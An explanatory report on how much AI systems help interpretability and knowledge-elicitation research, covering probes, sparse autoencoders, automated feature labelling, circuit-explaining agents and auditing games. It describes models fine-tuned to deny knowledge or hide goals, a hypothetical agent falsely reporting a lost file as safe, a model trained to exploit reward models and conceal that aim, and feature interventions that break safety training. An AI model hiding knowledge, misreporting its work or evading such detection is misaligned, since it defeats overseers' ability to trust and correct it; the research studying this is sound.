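# How much current AI systems contribute to interpretability and knowledge-elicitation research

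## What is knowledge-elicitation research, and what would count as an AI contribution to it?

Knowledge-elicitation research looks for ways to find out what an AI model knows, or what its goals are, when people cannot rely on the model's own statements. It overlaps heavily with interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Early interpretability work was mostly manual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes researchers inspecting single neurons and writing down what they saw. AI systems now do part of this work, and how useful their help is remains an open question.

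*Knowledge elicitation* is any method for getting a model's *latent knowledge* out in a form people can use. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and uses internally, whether or not it reports it. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's files to a new server when a disk fails and one file is lost. The agent receives an error message and later leaves the file out of its index of the new server, but it tells the customer in its closing message that every file arrived safely. An engineer has recorded the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text, and a simple classifier run on those numbers returns "file lost". The model held this information and used it to build the index, but did not report it.

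To define what a model "knows", *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) credits it with believing a fact if the text in front of it clearly contains the fact, if it readily states the fact once someone removes the pressure to deny it, or if it did well on training data that it could only have done well on by absorbing the fact. The lost file meets the first condition, so a careful reader of the log could catch the lie. The other two conditions cover the harder cases, where the log contains no evidence of the lie.

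Researchers have built such cases on purpose. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions as if the user were a woman, and also to deny having any idea of the user's gender. The fine-tuned model picked the gender-appropriate answer about as often as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt, so it had the information. When asked, it denied this, and during the denial its middle layers carried strong signals for "female" (in examples that the paper admits are cherry-picked). Hollinsworth and colleagues went a step further and compared two fine-tuned models that both deny the same hidden goal. One of them has the goal and the other doesn't. With the reasoning text removed the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, yet a classifier on the activations told the lies from the honest denials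 with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 50%.)

### The problem as the Alignment Research Center stated it

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name. Its running example is the SmartVault, a building whose AI system guards a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera stream and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those sequences look good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere inside, or it could not have predicted the video.

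The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor, so developers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. But two very different reporters fit that training data. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. People are right on the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't select for the honest one. If some labels are wrong because people made mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is too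 subtle for a person to notice, which is when someone would want to ask.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the file example, if developers train a reporter on transfers the customer has checked, it may learn to report what the customer would think happened to the file.

ARC rejected a method as soon as anyone could describe one plausible world in which it fails, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that any method could survive this test. One rejected idea was to have AI assistants speed up science so that human understanding keeps pace with the model's. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do the science as well as they can. They objected that ordinary training by gradient descent might pick up some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than anything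 resembling science. The model would then still know things that the best-informed human does not, and the reporter could simulate that human instead of reporting what the model knows. This worst-case argument gives a reason to doubt that AI help is enough for every possible model, but it doesn't settle how much AI helps with the models people actually have.

### Two instruments

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to read off one property, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind is linear:

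p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and one position in the text, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the property holds. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on examples labeled "yes" and low on the others.

The formula is easier than the rest of the work. A researcher also has to define the property precisely enough to label examples of it, and choose where in the model to look. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read the last token of each prompt, which comes after the relevant text, and chose layer 20 of the model Gemma-2-9B after comparing layers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer. Labelling can be a large job. Hollinsworth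 and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts for probe training.

Then someone has to interpret the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of probes: they find only concepts that a researcher already thought to look for, and they detect correlations. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as it must for the information to count as latent knowledge. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

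A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end and needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ W f + b, with f mostly zero

The columns of W are the directions, and they far outnumber the entries of h. The vector f gives the amount of each direction, and b is again a learned offset. A second small network, the encoder, computes f from h; *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) writes it as a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. Training rewards a close reconstruction of h and limits the number of non-zero entries in f through a penalty or a cap. The dictionary is this wide because of a hypothesis called superposition: a model may pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once.

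Each direction in the dictionary is a *feature*, which ideally stands for one concept. The researcher chooses the layer and the width of the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this width is separate from the unknown number of features the model really has, so the directions are only candidates. Rewriting the model's activations in terms of these directions also loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-direction SAE inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

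With an SAE, the engineer in the file example would not need labelled examples of lost files. But she would get a list of unnamed active features and have to work out that one of them means something like "missing data". The usual method is to read the passages where a feature is most active, propose a description, and test whether the description predicts where else the feature fires. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, and language models took over much of this step early.

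### Why it matters when the help arrives

One reason to give this research to AI systems is to save labour. A more ambitious reason is the *bootstrapping argument*, which holds that present elicitation methods need only work on early AI systems, because those systems can then help build better methods for their successors. Christiano and colleagues describe a version of it as one of two hopes that optimists about alignment tend to hold. In this version, developers train only weaker systems, using techniques that break tasks into pieces people can follow, and those systems then solve the harder problem. The argument requires AI systems that can advance the research while people can still rely on what they report, either because the systems are honest or because existing methods would catch them if they weren't. The help would come too late if a model that could improve a probe could also add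 a flaw to it unnoticed. ARC worried that the period of reliable help could be short, since a method that works on human-level systems might break down soon afterwards with little warning.

### Useful work and checkable work

The argument therefore depends on AI help being both useful and checkable, which are easy to confuse. Help is *useful* if the work advances faster or further with the AI than without it, and *checkable* if people can tell whether a given output is right.

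Work can be fully checkable and still not be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets with known answers and tested whether probes built on SAE features improve on ordinary ones. For each dataset, they tried a set of standard methods, kept the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on test data, both with and without SAE probes in the set. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance, because the method that does best in validation can still do worse on the test. Adding them didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either. An SAE is a tool and not an AI researcher, but an AI researcher could likewise produce results that can all be graded and still make no progress.

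The same paper contains a modest example of the reverse. On a few datasets, the SAE probes did badly when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each probe's eight main features, then had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by how relevant they sounded. For a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and by 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight. The descriptions helped even though there is no ground truth for what the features mean. People can check whether a description predicts a feature's activity, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study in which human annotators gave the same direction very different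 meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

That case was easier because the final task had labels, so the benefit could be measured. The SmartVault has no such labels, and if an AI system proposes a way to make a reporter honest about things that no human can verify, people may be unable to check either the proposal or its benefit. Some experiments imitate this problem on a small scale with *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which experimenters train a stronger model only on a weaker model's labels and withhold the true answers.

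### Four levels of contribution

"AI contributed to the research" can mean many things, so this report separates four levels of contribution. The ordering is specific to this report and is not established in the field.

1. **Doing one fixed step.** People design the procedure and an AI system fills one slot in it, such as describing a feature. In *Telling FIBS*, the model Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each action of an agent served the user's task or a hidden one.
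2. **Running an investigation with given tools.** The AI system decides what to examine next, which tool to use and when to stop. An agent that searches a model for a deliberately planted behaviour, the test known as an auditing game, works at this level. The "auditor" of Cywiński and colleagues mostly doesn't, despite its name: it is a small model that receives the output of a tool and makes a guess.
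3. **Improving a method.** The AI system designs a better probe, SAE or training procedure, where people have already agreed on what "better" means.
4. **Choosing the question and the test of success.** Hollinsworth and colleagues decided to detect *knowing falsehoods* instead of deception, because deception involves intent and intent is hard to label. Every number in their paper depends on that choice, and so does the fact that their probes do not aim to catch statements that are misleading but true.

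A higher-level contribution isn't necessarily more valuable. A million decent feature descriptions could easily be worth more than a new kind of probe that nobody adopts. Published work also doesn't always fit neatly into one level. The AI use statement in *Telling FIBS* lists generating data, implementing methods, interpreting results, giving feedback on the methodology and criticising the definition of a knowing falsehood. These uses span all four levels, but a reader still can't tell how much worse the paper would have been without AI.

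### Uplift

Such a list omits *uplift*, which is how much better the work goes with an AI system or tool than with the best alternative on the same budget. Uplift is the difference between two results, so it can't be calculated from one success rate alone.

*Telling FIBS* compares probes with a simpler method: asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, the paper's most elaborate probe reached a median AUROC of 90.8%, while the simpler method reached 91.3%. Reading the activations therefore typically added almost nothing on this test. The best probes did beat the simpler method at catching agents in the middle of sabotage, so the benefit depends on the task. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* makes a similar comparison with a classifier that uses only the words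 of the text, because a probe that merely detects suspicious vocabulary reveals nothing about the model's knowledge.

A baseline can change how a success is interpreted. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a team that investigated a model with a hidden objective and found the telltale training data by searching through SAE features, after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Anthropic then found that an ordinary semantic search over the training data with the same prompt was equally effective, so the success was not clear evidence that the team had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. The SAE was more useful for explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching with the recipe as the query returns more recipes, whereas the active features pointed to the hidden objective.

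For AI systems that do research, "on the same budget" is probably the hardest part of the definition to meet. The alternative may be a person, a simpler script, or a blind search that uses the same amount of computation. The budget should also include the hours people spend checking and repairing the AI's output. An agent that finishes a task in an hour has saved nothing if a researcher then needs a day to check the result.

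## How well do AI systems explain the features and circuits inside a model?

Language models have been used to describe the parts of other language models since 2023, which gives this area of interpretability the longest record of AI help. That year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed a model text excerpts with a single neuron's activation marked on each token (a word or piece of a word), and asked what the neuron responded to. To score the answer, they had a language model guess the neuron's activation on each token of new text using only that description, then measured the correlation between the guesses and the real values.

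In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source models and tools, released a cheaper pipeline for SAE features. Its software for this, Delphi, is now a common baseline. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the target model and its SAE, and keep passages in which the chosen feature is active.
2. Mark the active tokens in each passage and ask a language model what they have in common. In one of EleutherAI's examples the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good description would be something like "English idioms".
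3. Score the description by *detection*. A language model reads the description and a mixture of passages, and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active passages per feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random inactive ones.
4. Score it again by *fuzzing*. Here every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the language model has to tell which markings are correct.

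The language model has two fixed tasks, describing features and scoring the descriptions. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The savings came largely from scoring. Guessing an activation for every token took prompts of about 24,000 tokens, while detection and fuzzing need fewer than 800.

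Both scores treat a description as a rule for sorting text, which makes descriptions that are too narrow easier to catch than ones that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only "don't", detection will expose the error because the rule misses the passages with "won't". A label that just says "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still score well because twenty random passages will rarely contain "stop" in any other context. Fuzzing should be stricter than detection, but in practice EleutherAI's scoring model mostly failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages.

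### How often the labels are wrong

A score doesn't measure whether a researcher would accept the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked this by hand in a project for SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. They judged Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, against five criteria. A label had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in a sentence or two, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output.

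Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the preceding text, although the features were about what the model would produce next. Two were false, and one of these described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it fires on tokens that end in "u". The last three were unreadable, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges for a feature that responds to dates and times in formal event announcements.

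The seven labels that missed an effect on the output are the least surprising failures, because the pipeline, as run, never examined which tokens a feature makes more likely. EleutherAI ran into the same problem in 2024 with a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation. The passages didn't reveal its meaning, but the feature promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". When given the list of promoted tokens, Llama corrected its description.

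### What an agent adds

Researchers can test one of these labels by writing sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, checking weak activations as well as strong ones, and changing the label when it fails. They can also *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, then see what changes. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools to do these things itself. An early example, MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024), studied vision models by generating and editing images to find out what a neuron responds to.

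Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent of this kind for SAE features, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Its most useful tool tested a hypothesis on positive examples, negative examples, pairs of texts that differ only in the supposed trigger, and sentences meant to disprove the current label. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that it was about recorded evidence. Delphi had labelled another feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television.

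They then compared three sets of labels for 27 features, written by Delphi, the agent and interpretability researchers. The researchers had access to Neuronpedia, a public website where people can browse features, try out prompts and steer models. The third score in the table is based on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
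|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

By these measures, the agent brings no improvement, and the experts score much worse than a single call to a language model. Nearly all of the experts' deficit comes from the two tests in which a language model has to apply the label as a rule. They trail Delphi by 27 points on detection but by less than 2 on embeddings.

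Feature 1 shows how this happens. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label covered "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and also "to" in "to date". It scored 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who applied the human label correctly would pick every passage that fits Delphi's label, plus those with "thus far" or "to date". The extra passages would lower the score only if those phrases were common among the inactive passages, and they are rare in ordinary text. So the human label should have scored about as well as Delphi's. Most of the gap probably arose because the scoring model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplied a label that set several conditions on individual tokens.

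The human label for feature 11 scored low for a different reason. The label, "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications", scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The human label may well be the better account of what the feature does, but a detection test can't show this, because the scorer would have to predict what Gemma was about to write.

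### Is the limit in the features or in the scorer?

Parkhamchuk and Payne take their result as weak evidence that the SAE itself limits how well its features can be explained, because many features are too messy for any short description to predict all their activity, whoever writes it. They point out that the strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, look much noisier. They also sorted the features by how far their activity concentrates on a single token. The best score from any method averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the most spread out.

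Messy features may explain some of the low scores, though each of those two groups holds only five features, and scores would also fall if Haiku found spread-out features harder to judge. But messy features can't explain the gap between people and machines. On the most concentrated features, where a good label should be easy to write, the agent averaged 91.6% and the human experts 70.0%. Noise is an even less likely explanation for the scores on Feature 7. Its human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it was accurate when the researchers tested it by hand. Noise in a feature should pull a score towards 50%, so a score of 26.5% suggests that the scorer was applying the label backwards.

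A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both automated methods, so neither had reached the best possible performance.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the features are the limit, the field needs better SAEs, which researchers have also asked AI systems to design. If the scorer is the limit, the field needs a better test, and an easy way to check this would be to have people apply both labels for feature 1 to the same passages.

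The scorer also affected what the agent did. While investigating feature 7, the agent ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword its label for a 2% gain. It rarely used the steering tool, which Parkhamchuk and Payne had built for the features that Delphi gets wrong, because steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while EleutherAI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet works out at about half a cent. Its uplift on the official score was slightly negative, and it cost much more. They did not measure its benefit to human readers, who might prefer its shorter labels.

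### InterpAgent and the problem of counting wins

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a better result with InterpAgent, a system that keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, then runs them through the target model. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference in activation, and revises them based on what failed. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, the system reports that the feature has more than one meaning.

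The main experiment gave each feature a one-shot label and up to four rounds of refinement, then ranked the descriptions. A refined description ranked first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini.

These win rates don't show that refinement improves the average label. The one-shot label competes with four refined ones, so if all five were equally good, a refined one would win 80% of the time. Claude's result (on 60 features) and Gemini's (on 300) are about what chance would give. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won 36.6% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance.

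The ranking also looks noisy. In one of the paper's case studies, a feature fires on informal French, and two of its refined descriptions are almost the same. Both describe colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. One separated the prompts meant to activate the feature from the controls well, with an effect size of 2.24. The other scored −0.72, which means the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. The difference presumably comes from the prompts, which the agent writes afresh for each description. Refinement did fix a mistake, since the one-shot label for this feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and missed the French. With GPT-4o mini, refinement costs some 30 times as much as a one-shot label, but only about $0.006 a feature.

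### Searching for a feature

In the work discussed so far, the agent was given a feature and had to describe it. InterpAgent has a component for the opposite task, finding the features that represent a given concept. A person supplies prompts sorted into groups, such as languages. The program records how active every feature is on every prompt and runs standard statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the rest. A language model then screens these candidates and rejects nearly all of them. For Semitic languages, it kept 6 of 3,394.

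Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the method on the neurons of a small transformer trained on Python code. Other researchers had already analysed this model by hand and identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The program found two of the four in under two minutes, compared with roughly a day of a researcher's time. But people had already sorted the prompts into 16 kinds of Python syntax, including single-quoted and double-quoted strings. The hard part of the original work may have been realising that the distinction between these two kinds of string mattered.

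Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, test the search more systematically. They gave ten agents a concept and a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, and asked each for the single feature that represents the concept best. An agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time and receives either the most active features or the activations of candidates that it names. The 20 tasks include Portuguese, cats, tax filing and reports of clinical symptoms. Each submitted feature gets three scores:

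Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

In the first formula, r_f is the average rank of the agent's feature among all features, sorted by activation on texts about the concept, and r_exp is the average rank of a reference feature that experts chose. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates those texts from confusing and unrelated ones. For steering, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the target model's answers. T_f is the average score with the feature's direction added, T_base with no change, and T_random with a random direction added.

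| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |

The expert baseline has a rank score of 100 by definition. For most concepts, the benchmark's designers picked the expert feature by checking candidates on the same texts that later scored the agents, which partly explains the baseline's near-perfect selectivity. A six-point gap in selectivity may therefore mean very little.

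The steering gap is much larger and doesn't have this problem. But the agents' interface returned only activations and ranks, so they had to submit a feature without trying to steer with it. Tan and colleagues present steering as a weakness of current agents. I think the gap reflects the features at least as much as the agents, because a feature that responds to a concept often fails to produce it. One of the Portuguese runs shows how loosely the rank and steering scores are connected. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature with an average position of about 643, compared with 13 for the expert's feature, and got a rank score of 4. But its steering score was 88.75, slightly better than the expert's 85.

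The transcripts are more informative about the agents' ability than the averages. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature that fired strongly on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which also activated the feature, and concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat". It rejected the candidate and found the expert's feature. In two other cases, the agents designed the right experiment but misread the result. On Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). On clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that fired at 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

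The benchmark's main comparison does not include a simple script, such as one that picks the feature whose activation differs most between a few texts about the concept and a few other texts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the agents' selectivity such a script could match.

### Explaining circuits

A *circuit* is a set of model components that together perform a task. The best-known example is the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its components are mostly *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Programs can already find which heads matter for a task, but it is still mostly people who work out what each head does.

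Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent studies one component at a time and can do three main kinds of experiment:

- see which tokens a head attends to;
- translate a layer's activations into the words that they favour;
- replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence, and observe what changes in the prediction.

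In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Many of its tests were good. For example, to test whether a head in the IOI task tracked people or grammatical roles, it wrote a sentence about a company and a client. Afterwards, Claude grouped the components by function, as human researchers usually do.

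The comparison used six published analyses. Two concerned IOI in different models, and the others covered comparing numbers, forming acronyms, remembering the colours of objects, and tracking which item is in which box. The circuits contained between 8 and 64 heads. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published description. On this test the agent came fairly close to the experts but rarely agreed with them completely. A one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments, did about as well.

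Haklay and colleagues then spend most of the paper on why this apparent success should not convince anyone.

One reason is that the published answers are not always right. Researchers had described head 2.6 in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran 150 ordinary texts through the model, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases, but the judge would still have marked the agent wrong for disagreeing with the published description.

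A more serious problem is that the models may remember published circuits. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experiments to run, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and gave the role of each. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent's ordinary work would not have revealed this, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

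Claude could also guess a circuit's algorithm from the task alone. For tracking items in boxes, it proposed an algorithm broadly similar to the published circuit, which it did not appear to remember. Such a task can be done in a limited number of ways, and anyone who has read about a few circuits can propose a plausible one.

To test how much the Claude agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each real IOI result with a shuffled copy, varying the shuffled share from 0 to 100%. Accuracy dropped sharply once that share exceeded 70%, so Claude wasn't working from memory alone. Below 70%, accuracy hardly dropped. Claude may still have seen the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't show which.

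### A test without published answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that compares heads with each other instead of with a paper. If two heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. One part of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. The distance between two heads is

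dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the two heads exchange that part. With these distances one can calculate a *silhouette score* for any grouping of the heads. It compares how close a head is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. Higher is better.

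| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups score clearly better than random ones on every circuit, but well below the published groups on three of the five, so the near-parity with experts on the earlier test doesn't hold on this one. The agent has no consistent advantage over the one-shot version on this test either. Results varied a lot from run to run, and on acronyms the best run of each system scored 0.30, higher than the published grouping.

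The swap test gives the published groups of heads for coloured objects a score of only 0.02, so either humans grouped those heads badly or the test misses what they have in common. The test also doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads together and still be wrong about what they do.

### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, start from 84 small transformers that implement known short programs, so the correct role of each component is also known. One program, for example, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and writes code to test that role by intervening on the model. It can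 try up to three hypotheses per component.

The agent had to choose one of five roles for each of 163 components, describe the component in words, and say what the whole circuit computes. The last row below gives the share of the agent's code that ran without error.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
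| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row flatters the agents somewhat. The commonest role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would give 44%. The third row is harder to interpret, because an agent can often work out what a circuit computes from its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues caught this happening. They gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same model and information but no set procedure. It identified the task exactly as often as HyVE, 76.7% of the time. In only 15 of the 31 cases had it intervened on the model to test its explanation, and in four it had never loaded the model at all. The descriptions of components are therefore the better measure of whether the agent understood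 the circuit, and on those the best score is 0.59. (Other researchers have built agents that check an interpretability study's code and data as well as its conclusions.)

Unlike the feature studies, this study gives some evidence that experiments help. Without the testing stage, Gemini's accuracy on the task fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%, though the quality of their descriptions fell by only 0.06 or 0.07. The models were good at proposing hypotheses that fitted what they had seen, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed.

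These circuits are tiny, with about two components on average. Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a natural circuit, a group of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Its discoverers published it after the tested models' training cutoffs, so the models are less likely to have recalled the published explanation. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, because it often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's drop suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

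### Reading attribution graphs

Newer methods describe a circuit in terms of features instead of attention heads. An *attribution graph* shows which features were active while a model processed one prompt, and how strongly each influenced the others. These graphs are large, so people have to group related features by hand to understand them.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to form the groups. They tested this on two-step questions about capitals. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model must first identify Texas. The language model formed a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is their more persuasive result, because the right answer is clear. They also found the groups as interpretable as those of human annotators, but they judged this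 with automated metrics, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's work with experts gives reason for caution when such metrics are used to compare people with machines. As a demonstration, they annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's time.

In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues let agents explore the graph to answer a question in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. They tested the system on three tasks: finding spurious features in probes, uncovering what models had learned to keep secret, and breaking a model's safety training by intervening on its features. On each task it matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. Because the experimenters know the secret, they can check an agent's answer more easily than they could check a description of an attention head. But a correct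 answer doesn't show that the agent read the graph correctly, because an agent can find the answer in other ways, as Claude Code did without examining the model's internals.

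## How often do auditing agents find what a model hides?

In an *auditing game*, a *red team* trains a model with a planted secret, and a *blue team* that doesn't know how the model was trained has to work out what is wrong with it. Because the secret is known, a referee can grade the blue team's answer, and researchers can count how often an auditing agent succeeds. The count covers only secrets that people thought of planting, and some of those are much easier to find than others.

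### The game that people played first

Later auditing games follow the design of Anthropic's March 2025 study of hidden objectives. The fastest team in that study won using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), though a plain text search could have replaced it. The planted objective involves *reward models*, which are trained to imitate human ratings. During training, a chatbot learns to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Because the reward model imitates human ratings imperfectly, a chatbot can earn high scores with bad answers by exploiting its errors.

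Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was a liking for any recipe with chocolate in it, which led to the chocolate omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented the errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors left out of this second stage. Only the model's belief that reward models rate them highly links the 52 behaviours, so this is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just 47 habits.

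At first the model readily admitted this aim, which would have made the audit too easy. The red team therefore trained it never to admit the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

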